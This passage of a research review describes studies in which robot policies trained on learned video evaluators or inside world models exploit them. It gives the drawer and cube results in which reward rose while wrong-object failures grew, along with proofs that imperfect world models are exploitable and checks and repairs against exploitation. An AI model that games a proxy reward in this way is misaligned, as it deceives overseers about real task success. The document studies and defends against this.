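RoboReward-8B did worse, with wrong-object failures rising twice as much as successes. The third row shows results for the reward that Liang and colleagues used on their real robot, which combines a cost for every step with Robometer's progress estimate and ends the episode when Robometer detects success. Luo and colleagues instead added up this reward over each full-length episode and gave the total at the end, so their test doesn't exactly match the original setup. But the stopping rule itself looks unreliable here, because in a separate set of drawer episodes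 it accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and only 73 per cent of successes.

The effect was smaller from a different starting policy and drawer layout. Five Robometer runs raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. In the three runs on dense true rewards described earlier, wrong-object failures fell by 1.6 points. This starting policy was less clean because it had already trained on both RoboReward and Robometer scores. But every policy attempted the same test episodes, so the results show where the new failures came from. Over the five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy mostly learned to open a drawer where it had previously failed to open one, without reliably learning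 which drawer to open.

Several technical explanations can be ruled out. The Robometer and control policies had about the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The difference between them also remained at upper-drawer thresholds from 5 to 50 millimetres. For policies trained from the second starting policy, the rise in wrong-object failures also appeared with the original 100-step denoising procedure instead of the five-step version used in training.

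### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then built a matching cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and tested the policies on it without further training. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 40 of each of six trained policies, three per reward. They ran the trials in random order so that a gradual change in the equipment couldn't favour one reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
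|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the real robot failed by opening the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with Robometer than with the control reward (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25 points). Each Robometer policy had 9 to 11 such failures in 40 trials and each control policy had 3 to 5, so the difference doesn't depend on one bad policy. The evidence on success is weaker, since Robometer's gain of 6.7 points could be due to chance.

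An earlier test of three policies from the other starting point showed changes in the same direction. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent with Robometer rewards and fell from 22.5 to 17.5 per cent with true-completion rewards, but neither change was statistically significant with 40 trials per policy.

These trials show that a bad habit learned in simulation can carry over to a physical robot. They don't show what would happen if the robot trained on real images. Robometer's scores on videos of the starting policy suggest the problem would be at least as bad, because wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes only 0.34.

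### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would normally check that the evaluator separates successes from failures, and that true success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure of how well an evaluator separates successes from failures is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 test attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when the only failures included were those with the wrong drawer, it was 0.539, close to random guessing.

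The overall figure is an average of the AUROCs for the different kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were something else, usually an attempt that achieved little. Robometer separated successes from this larger group with an AUROC of 0.914, so the total is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall AUROC mainly measures how well Robometer separates attempts that open a drawer from attempts that don't. It would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. For the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues pooled nearly 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training. The overall AUROC was 0.813, even though Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.372.

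The rise in success is no more reassuring. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, nearly the same as for the hypothetical robot in the previous section. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above average, so the reweighting formula predicts that both will become more frequent.

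Luo and colleagues checked how well the formula describes the drawer runs by reweighting the starting policy's attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For the control reward, it predicted a small fall in wrong-object failures, but they rose by 1.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These calculations were made after training, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast. The formula also underestimated the harm from Robometer, perhaps because the policy learned movements absent from its earlier attempts.

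Robometer's error seems to come from how it handles the instruction. Luo and colleagues took 3,584 recorded attempts and scored them again with different instructions:

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, with average scores of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top.

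Robometer's training included videos paired with wrong instructions taken from other tasks, but two randomly chosen tasks will seldom differ only in which drawer the robot should open. A model can therefore learn to reject most of the mismatched pairs without learning to tell drawers apart.

### Three predictions about stacking cubes

Luo and colleagues also made predictions, because an explanation found after the fact can fit almost any result. In their second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations split evenly between stacking the red cube and stacking the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so if the two cubes swapped places, it usually went to the same spot and stacked the other cube.

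This changes which scores matter. When the robot stacks a cube at all, training can mainly shift it from one position to the other, so a wrong stack replaces a right one. The average over all attempts, which includes many with no stack, is no longer the relevant comparison. Robometer's average scores for the starting policy's stacks, with a decoy that was nearly the same red, were as follows:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the upper position | Taken from the lower position |
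|---|---|---|
| Requested cube | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

When the stacked cube comes from the same position, Robometer scores the requested cube slightly higher than the decoy. But position affects the score more, with cubes from the lower position scoring higher even though position is irrelevant to the instruction. If the decoy is in the lower position, a wrong stack scores 0.67 and a right one 0.55, so training should favour the decoy. If the cubes swap places, the right stack scores 0.73 and the wrong one 0.52, so training should favour the requested cube.

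In a third setup, the requested cube was in the upper position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, averaging 0.17 from the lower position. Because the policy chooses between positions in much the same way with either decoy, Luo and colleagues averaged the scores across both decoys and predicted that training would favour the upper position.

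They fixed each prediction before the corresponding training runs and trained three policies on Robometer in each setup:

| Requested cube | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper position | Near-red | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Lower position | Near-red | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Upper position | Near-red or blue | No rise | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the setup with the rise in wrong stacks, policies trained on true success ended with none. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 per cent. The same frozen evaluator, task and algorithm could therefore produce a good policy or a harmful one, depending on which cube was in which position.

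In the third and most informative result, many training episodes had the requested cube in the upper position and a near-red decoy in the lower one, the same arrangement as in the setup where wrong stacks rose to 69 per cent. Adding episodes with a blue decoy reversed the outcome. A simpler calculation that treats each decoy colour separately would have wrongly predicted that the policy would come to favour the near-red cube. To predict the outcome correctly, Luo and colleagues had to know how the policy chose between the cubes. That was easy to find out with two cubes and two positions, but it could be much harder for a general-purpose robot in a cluttered kitchen.

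### When success itself fell

In the drawer runs described so far, the harm was hidden behind rising success. Luo and colleagues also produced outright overoptimisation.

For these runs, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a small selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences at the start of each episode. Each sequence produces a particular range of behaviour, so the robot can't learn anything new, but training can easily push it towards the sequences with the highest scores. Besides Robometer, they tested LIV, which measures how well the final image matches the instruction. The table pools the test attempts from nine runs.

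| Task, evaluator and algorithm | Runs | Success before | Success after | Success with true reward | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer, PPO | 3 | 22% | 7% | 64% | 20% → 83% |
| Drawer, Robometer, GRPO | 2 | 17% | 6% | 88% | 17% → 84% |
| Stacking with blue decoy, LIV, PPO and GRPO | 4 | 32% | 6% | 88% | 28% → 69% |

The true-reward column shows that good sequences were available, but training on the learned score moved the robot away from them. In one GRPO run with Robometer, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64. Success fell in all nine runs, and in seven of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance.

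This fits the previous section's account of strong optimisation, in which the highest scores matter more than the averages. Among the nearly 21,000 drawer attempts mentioned above, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. A selector that concentrates on the top of the ranking will therefore pick many of these failures.

These nine runs come from the worst combinations of task and evaluator. Luo and colleagues trained 20 selectors in total and tested each stacking selector with both decoy colours, which gave 29 cases. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. In the six runs where LIV scored the drawer task, these failures never clearly increased, but success didn't reliably improve either.

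The reweighting formula predicted the changes well across this mixture of harmful and harmless cases. In the 26 cases where Luo and colleagues could apply it, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. However, the formula needed the rise in the evaluator's score from each completed run to determine how strong the optimisation had been. The correlations therefore show that it can predict how a given rise in score will change the policy, but not how far the score will rise.

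### How general is the effect?

The evidence that Robometer caused the extra wrong-object failures in the drawer task is strong, because only the reward differed between the runs and the controls. It is much less clear how common the effect is. Luo and colleagues trained whole policies on only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and tested only the drawer task on hardware. Each policy was built for a single task. A general-purpose policy that has learned to follow many instructions might choose the right object more often from the start, so training would have fewer wrong-object failures to reinforce.

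Both tasks also have a tempting wrong object close to the right one, and both starting policies were weak. Weak policies should be especially vulnerable because their many fumbled attempts keep the average score low. With Robometer's drawer scores, the reweighting rule predicts that wrong-object failures will become more common until there are only about seven other failures for every 100 successes. A policy that already succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts could still be above that ratio, but the increase should be slow because its average score would be very close to that of a wrong-object failure, though nobody has tested this.

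The choice of evaluators also matters. Luo and colleagues tested Robometer, RoboReward-8B and LIV, but not Flora-Rewarder or GPT-6 Astra, which rank robot attempts more accurately. Better overall ranking doesn't guarantee that a model can identify the drawer named in the instruction. The instruction swap could test this using only recorded videos, without any training.

Before *CriticHack*, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate evaluators trained better policies, and Tian and colleagues found the same pattern. In Tian and colleagues' study, an evaluator with a rank correlation of 0.38 with the true reward left the robot arm near zero success, while one with a correlation of 0.59 trained a policy about as good as the one trained on the true reward. Wan and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the gap when they wrote in September 2026, one month before *CriticHack*, that the controlled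 comparison between an evaluator's agreement with people and the policy it trains "has yet to be run" on robots. *CriticHack* supplied the case that concerned them and that neither earlier study had shown, an evaluator that looks accurate on ordinary attempts but still trains the robot to make a specific mistake. Wan and colleagues also noted that robotics has no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit different evaluators, and tests of three evaluators on two tasks don't yet provide one.

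## What changes when a world model also generates the episodes?

Each drawer policy practised for 5,040 episodes in a physics simulator. On a real arm, someone would have had to watch the robot and reset the drawers for every episode. A *world model* can replace both the simulator and the arm during practice. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the video that the robot's camera would capture if the robot took certain actions.

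The policy trains on generated video, so the robot doesn't move until someone tests the trained policy. Each episode starts from a single camera image. The policy chooses a short series of actions, the world model generates a video of their effects, and the last frame of that video becomes the policy's next observation. After several such rounds, an evaluator scores the whole video. An algorithm such as GRPO then updates the policy by comparing the scores of several attempts from the same start.

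The robot usually has to move beforehand, though, because the world model needs recordings to learn from. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a robot make 80 attempts at each task and used the recordings to train both the world model and the evaluator.

### Two models can be wrong

The policy can still exploit an evaluator that accepts failures, but the generated video can also be wrong. World models sometimes show an object jumping into the gripper before the gripper touches it. If the video then shows the robot carrying the object to a bowl, an evaluator that reports success has judged the video correctly, even though a real robot making the same movements would have carried nothing.

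Wan and colleagues use the term *outcome preservation* for the property that is missing here: a generated video should end in the same success or failure as the real execution. Even a very good evaluator can't make up for its absence. Suppose the world model shows a success in 20 per cent of the attempts that would really fail, and the evaluator accepts 95 per cent of the successes it sees and 5 per cent of the failures. A real failure then earns the reward with probability

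0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23.

A perfect evaluator would only lower this to 0.20, because it would accept every false success in the videos.

This calculation treats the two kinds of error as independent, but a policy could learn movements that combine them. For example, if the robot turns its gripper so that it hides the object, the world model may stop tracking whether the gripper holds anything, and the evaluator can't distinguish a full gripper from an empty one.

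False videos also mislead the policy, since they are its only observations. If the video shows a missed grasp as a success, the policy then practises carrying an object that in reality would still be on the table.

### Are evaluators less accurate on generated video?

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), from a group at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, provides the most detailed comparison. It describes a world model trained on about a million real and simulated trajectories. The evaluator is a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned on labelled videos. It judged success correctly in 92.6 per cent of 1,000 videos from a physics simulator and 91.4 per cent of 700 generated videos. The drop is probably small because the evaluator's training data included generated videos of the same kinds of task.

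The Beijing group's labels for the generated videos describe what each video shows, not what the actions would have done in reality, so the 91.4 per cent figure leaves out the world model's errors. Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error together. They recorded the actions a policy chose inside their world model, replayed them from the same start in a physics simulator, and compared the rewards with the true outcomes.

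They report macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for successes and one for failures, each of which combines precision and recall. Before training, it was 70.0 per cent on one task, in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. On 500 recorded simulator videos of that task and nine similar ones, the same evaluator's verdicts work out to a macro-F1 of 93.5 per cent. The generated videos therefore probably caused most of the wrong rewards, either by showing the wrong outcome or by being harder to judge.

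Agreement rose to 73.2 per cent after 25 rounds of training and 86.2 per cent after 50. If the policy had mainly been learning to exploit errors, agreement should have fallen. But competent attempts may also be easier to predict and judge, so the rise doesn't rule out some exploitation.

### Pelican-Sim's reward

The Beijing group first adapted its world model with 500 simulated attempts at the tasks in question, then froze both the world model and the evaluator. The policy, which had already learned from demonstrations, practised in the generated videos. The evaluator scored each video up to several successive points and gave three kinds of score:

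- p, the progress towards finishing the task;
- a, the *visual validity*, or how far the video is free of visual breakdown;
- q, the confidence that the complete video ends in success.

The reward for an attempt combines them:

R = Σ γ^(j−1) × a(j) × (p(j) − p(j−1)) + β × a(J) × q.

Here j counts the points, J is the last one, and β sets the weight of final success. If the video stays valid and there is no discounting, the changes in progress add up to the final progress. If the video starts to break down, further progress adds less to the reward. The training program also discards attempts whose final validity is too low.

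GRPO receives only the total, R, so this reward works more like a graded terminal reward than the dense reward the group calls it. The comparison with a binary reward for final success therefore mostly tests how much information one number per episode can convey.

The group tested all the policies in the physics simulator, using its true success check. The table shows averages over five tasks and three training runs.

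| Training after the demonstrations | True success | Gap to the oracle, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 21.1 |
| Imitating attempts that the evaluator accepted | 67.0% | 16.8 |
| World model, binary reward | 68.5% | 15.3 |
| World model, full reward | 75.4% | 8.4 |
| Physics simulator, true outcome | 83.8% | – |

The full reward closed 60 per cent of the gap between the starting policy and the oracle, while the binary reward closed 27 per cent. The full reward also did better on each of the five tasks, by 6 to 8 points. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* doesn't report the spread between runs, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment can't show whether progress or validity made the difference, because the binary reward lacked both.

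Validity weighting can also overstate progress. Suppose progress rises to 0.8 while the video is clean, then falls to 0.2 as validity drops to 0.5. The weighted changes add up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, although the final progress is only 0.2. The penalty for losing the object shrinks as validity falls, unless validity falls far enough for the program to discard the attempt. A clean video of an object jumping into the gripper may well get a high validity score.

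The oracle policy had both true rewards and accurate physics, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the 8.4-point gap. Training a third policy on the evaluator's scores inside the physics simulator would have separated the two effects.

Another test by the group does show that the world model matters. A policy proposed ten action sequences per attempt, a world model predicted a video for each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose video the evaluator scored highest. With the same evaluator, the success rate was 63.8 per cent with Pelican-Sim and 52.3 per cent with an older world model, Ctrl-World. Choosing by the true outcomes would have given 68.1 per cent. The comparison may favour Pelican-Sim somewhat if the generated videos in the evaluator's training data came from that model.

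### GroundedDream and the better video

Liu and colleagues focused on the world model's errors. A video model normally learns to match recordings pixel by pixel, so the few pixels where the gripper meets the object have little effect on training, even though this contact often decides the outcome. Liu and colleagues therefore added a training stage they call alignment. The world model receives the first image and the actions from a recorded attempt, successful or failed, and generates the next 3.2 seconds of video. A second network learns to tell the generated videos from the recordings, and the world model learns to reduce the differences that this network finds.

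This second network uses features from a pretrained video encoder instead of comparing pixels. These features reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks. The network processes the whole 3.2 seconds at once, which helps because the fingers often hide the moment of grasping, and whether the grasp worked becomes visible only when the arm lifts.

To test the aligned model, Liu and colleagues generated videos for action sequences with known outcomes. The evaluator's AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures rose from 0.712 to 0.849. On longer tasks, it rose only from 0.593 to 0.665, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

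The evaluator is a video classifier that estimates the probability of success in short windows of eight frames. The score for an attempt is the average of its two highest windows. The policy gets a terminal reward of 5 if this score exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on 500 labelled simulator videos. Macro-F1 weighs successes and failures equally, although false positives are often the more dangerous error in training. On separate simulator videos, the evaluator accepted 24 of 224 failures and missed 8 of 276 successes.

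This calibration doesn't correct for errors in generated video. Using the two best windows could make some of them worse, since a 12-second video has 45 windows and an object that briefly appears in the right place may be enough for a high score. Liu and colleagues don't test for this.

Their main comparison keeps the evaluator, threshold and algorithm fixed and changes only the world model. All the success rates below are true outcomes from the simulator or the robot. The rows for the two bowl tasks show averages over three training runs.

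| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained in the original world model | Trained in the aligned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside a ramekin (simulated) | 42% | 73% | 88% |
| Bowl in the centre (simulated) | 74% | 77% | 97% |
| Average of four tasks (real robot) | 31% | 39% | 51% |

On the centre bowl, training in the original world model achieved almost nothing, although the same evaluator later helped the policy reach 97 per cent. Better video also helped on the real robot, where each policy made 200 attempts, but half of those attempts still failed. No policy was trained on true outcomes for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to wrong rewards.

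### Success inside the model and success outside it

A developer can also use the world model to test a policy by counting how many generated videos the evaluator accepts, but this count can be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues tested one policy with the bowl moved away from its usual positions and compared the estimates with the simulator's results on the same 25 starting scenes per row.

| Task and bowl position | True success | Estimate, original world model | Estimate, aligned world model |
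|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, usual | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, moved | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, usual | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, moved | 68% | 88% | 76% |

When the bowl was moved in the first task, the policy never succeeded, but the original world model and the evaluator together counted more than a third of attempts as successes. World models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to overestimate success in this way, because when the policy does something unfamiliar, they generate the rest of the video as if it had worked.

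This makes the reward experiment in *Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) hard to interpret. The policy generates a series of actions together with a video predicting what will happen. After the policy was trained on demonstrations, half of its videos ended in success, but a separate world model, Ctrl-World, predicted that the accompanying actions would succeed only about a tenth of the time.

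Qiao and colleagues turned this mismatch into a reward that needs no trained evaluator. It penalises pixel differences between the expected video and the video that Ctrl-World predicts from the actions. It also penalises differences between the last predicted frame and a picture of the finished task.

They tested each part of the reward alone and both together on one task, closing a laptop. All three rewards rose steadily during training. A classifier judged success from the final frames of Ctrl-World's videos. By this measure, success rose quickly with all three rewards, peaked after about 10 updates, and then declined.

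Qiao and colleagues suggest that reward rose while success fell because the policy may have moved beyond what the frozen world model can predict, so that the videos got worse but the policy did not. The pattern also looks like overoptimisation, and testing an early and a late version of the policy on the robot would have distinguished the two explanations. They report robot results only for the full method, which raised success at closing the laptop from 11 to 34 out of 50 trials, and average success on four tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. The method clearly helped, but they compared the rewards only inside the world model, so the comparison can't show which reward produces the best policy on the robot.

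### Why imperfect world models are exploitable

Could a sufficiently good world model be safe to optimise in? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, gives a mostly negative answer, even if the reward is perfectly correct. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) its average return in the world model. The world model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

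J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

π is actually better, but π′ looks better in the world model. This meets the definition of a hackable proxy, except that the physics is wrong instead of the reward.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes at least one policy and all small variations of it. The set of all neural-network-like controllers with adjustable action probabilities is one example. On such a set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies have the same return in either the model or reality.

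The proof compares the small change to a policy that raises the real return fastest with the one that raises the return in the world model fastest. If these two directions differ at any policy, some change raises one return and lowers the other, which produces the pair of policies in the definition. If they never differ, the two returns rank policies identically. The result holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

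Restricting training to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite list of policies almost always allows some useful, unhackable proxy. The new paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

The theorem counts even the tiniest wrong ranking, so the researchers also ask when large ones are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in any probability that the world model assigns to what happens next, over all situations and actions. Reality and the world model can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

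H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

H is called the *safe horizon*. As a rule of thumb, the horizon must stay below √(ε/δ), so planning twice as far ahead requires a model with about a quarter of the error.

With the discount factor of 0.97 from the household experiments, the effective horizon is about 33 steps. To rule out disagreements larger than 0.1, we would need every probability in the world model to be correct to within about 0.009 percentage points. No video model is likely to come close to that accuracy. If we counted every distinct image as a different outcome, δ would probably be near its maximum of 1.

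This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula covers the worst possible task, with rewards at every step and errors where they do the most harm. The theory also assumes a finite number of situations and actions. As with hackable rewards, a harmful pair of policies can exist even if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. The policies trained in Pelican-Sim and GroundedDream did improve in tests outside their world models. The theorem shows why such tests remain necessary however good the videos get.

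### Withholding reward when the evidence is missing

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that gives credit for success only when it is visible. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to train the video world models, so the "policy" that might exploit the evaluator is the video generator.

With two general-purpose video evaluators, the rewards barely improved, and some poor videos scored well. Blur or an obstruction hid the faults in some of these videos. In others, the robot hardly moved, the background had lost its detail, or the motion was physically impossible.

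Their own evaluator uses a VLM in several steps. It first describes 32 frames without knowing the instruction, and separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the two, looks again at disputed frames, and consults a program that tracks moving points. The result is a score for the task (T), one for physical plausibility (P) and one for image quality (V), which a fixed formula combines:

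R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P).

This formula would still give a reward of 0.30 to a flawless video of a robot failing its task. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or if something essential is not visible. Partial progress visible in the video still receives partial credit. If the evaluator malfunctions, the program repeats the assessment or leaves the video out of training.

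Li and colleagues tested this on 60 videos that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress, using two different VLMs.

| Evaluator | Undeserved rewards, of 60 (Doubao 2.1 Pro / Qwen3.8 Flash) | Progress wrongly given zero, of 20 (Doubao / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct query | 50 / 57 | 1 / 0 |
| All steps, without the zero rule | 48 / 51 | 3 / 1 |
| All steps, with the zero rule | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

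The zero rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction in undeserved rewards. The two general-purpose evaluators rewarded all 60 videos. These figures are probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues used the same videos while developing 16 versions of their evaluator, and the reference labels came from an automatic process rather than people.

Li and colleagues then trained three world models with the Doubao version. Accuracy on questions about the content of the generated robot videos rose by 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 points. The training also used a new way of varying the videos, and they did no matched run with a different evaluator, so the evaluator's share of these gains is unknown. They didn't train a robot policy in the improved models.

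The zero rule would also suit policy training, where it would remove the reward for hiding the object behind the gripper. It offers less protection when a video clearly shows something false. If the object jumps into the gripper in full view, no evidence is missing, so the evaluator has to recognise that the movement is impossible.

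## How can exploitation be detected and reduced?

Neither Robometer's accuracy nor the rising success rate gave any warning that the robot was learning to open the wrong drawer. The scores of the starting policy's own failures did, and Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
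3. Score every attempt with the evaluator.
4. Flag the evaluator if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

As explained earlier, the competing attempts are all attempts in the drawer task, but only right stacks in the stacking task.

The check used between 120 and 512 episodes, while one training run used 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the episodes by watching the videos. In videos of the starting policy on the real arm, wrong-object failures scored far above the overall mean of 0.10, so the check flags Robometer on real images too.

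The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues trained whole policies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. In the five studies that the check flagged, wrong-object failures rose by 5 to 69 percentage points more with the evaluator than with the true reward, and in the other four they rose no more. The check also did better than AUROC, the usual accuracy measure. Across the drawer runs with the small selector, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with AUROC.

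However, all nine studies involve two tasks and one kind of failure, which someone had to identify before it could be measured. Nobody would have listed "hand between the camera and the object" as an outcome before a robot did it. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories would catch some of the failures nobody anticipated. A failure that never appears in 512 attempts cannot be scored, but its true rate could still be up to about 0.6 per cent, and training can make it common. The comparison of means is also reliable only under light optimisation, as the earlier calculations showed.

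*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers an audit with the same purpose for language models, where the known tricks include padding an answer.

### Evaluators held out of training

New failures can appear once training has started, so the developer needs a check that runs alongside it. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy with a panel of other evaluators that it never trained on. If the training evaluator's average score has risen by Δ(proxy) since the start and the panel's by Δ(panel), the *transfer ratio* is

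Δ(panel) / Δ(proxy).

Suppose the training evaluator's average rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the panel's from 0.30 to 0.40. The ratio of the panel's gain to the training evaluator's is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the gains are small. If the training score has risen by 0.02 and the panel's by 0.01, an error of 0.03 in the panel's figure moves the ratio anywhere between −1 and 2. Wan and colleagues therefore want papers to report both gains alongside the ratio. They also suggest running the panel on the attempts that the training evaluator accepted at each checkpoint and reporting the share that the panel rejects.

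One way to detect exploitation, taken from work on language models, is to check the training evaluator's scores against a separate panel of evaluators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. With a weak training evaluator, the reward showed gains that the panel didn't confirm, and the gap between the reward and the panel's scores widened as training went on.

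A panel can't detect a mistake that it shares with the training evaluator. Luo and colleagues' drawer results provide an example, although they didn't use them this way. Training on RoboReward-8B raised wrong-object failures twice as much as successes, yet it also raised RoboReward-8B's average score by about 0.095 and Robometer's by 0.057. With Robometer as a one-member panel, the transfer ratio is 0.6, which looks fairly healthy. Training on true completion raised Robometer's score by 0.067, so this panel could hardly have distinguished the good policies from the bad ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two evaluators use their scales differently, but rescaling the scores wouldn't expose the shared mistake.

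Checking the true outcomes of some attempts can reveal exploitation. If 30 per cent of the attempts an evaluator accepts are failures, a random sample of ten accepted attempts has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the evaluator's error on attempts from the first and last checkpoints, with the same labelling method, to see how much of the error training has produced.

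### Why calibration expires

A developer can calibrate the evaluator once using *conformal prediction*. The developer runs the evaluator on a set of attempts with known outcomes, records the size of its errors, and uses a high percentile of them as a margin around every later score. With the 95th percentile, the margin should contain the true value in about 95 per cent of later attempts, provided they come from the same pool as the calibration set.

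But training changes the pool, as in the kitchen example at the beginning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that accurate predictions on the old pool then guarantee nothing about the new one.

In the drawer task, this effect could double the error rate that a developer measured on the starting policy. Wrong-object failures made up 17 per cent of that policy's failures, and 34 per cent after training on Robometer. An evaluator with a cut-off that accepted half of the wrong-object failures and no other failures would therefore accept 8.5 per cent of all failures before training and 17 per cent after.

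According to Wan and colleagues, the guarantee of conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy but weakens if the policy is trained against the detector. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they need new labelled attempts to do so, and their guarantee applies only in the long run.

### Three repairs that failed

When the check flags an evaluator, the easiest response is to optimise less, but Luo and colleagues found that this only slows the effect. In the Robometer runs from their second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after 10 rounds. After 40 rounds, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the increase in failures but also gives up most of the improvement in success.

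Another idea is to cancel out the credit for opening any drawer by scoring each attempt twice, once with the real instruction and once with "open the top drawer", and subtracting the second score from the first. This fails because, as the instruction swap showed, Robometer scores attempts that opened the middle drawer higher when the instruction names the top one. After subtraction, these attempts average −0.07 and wrong-object failures average +0.02, so opening the wrong drawer gets a higher reward. The AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

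The third attempt set the reward to zero if any object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer further than that. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. A looser limit might reject fewer successes, but someone would have to choose it for each task.

### Putting the other objects back

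The repair that worked removes credit for moving the wrong object without penalizing a nudge. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the stored state behind each of the eight images that Robometer receives. It returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object unchanged, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images against the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new images show it closed.

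Luo and colleagues ran their check on this *re-rendered reward* before training with it. The stacking rows cover the arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had done the most harm.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competing attempts | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
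| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

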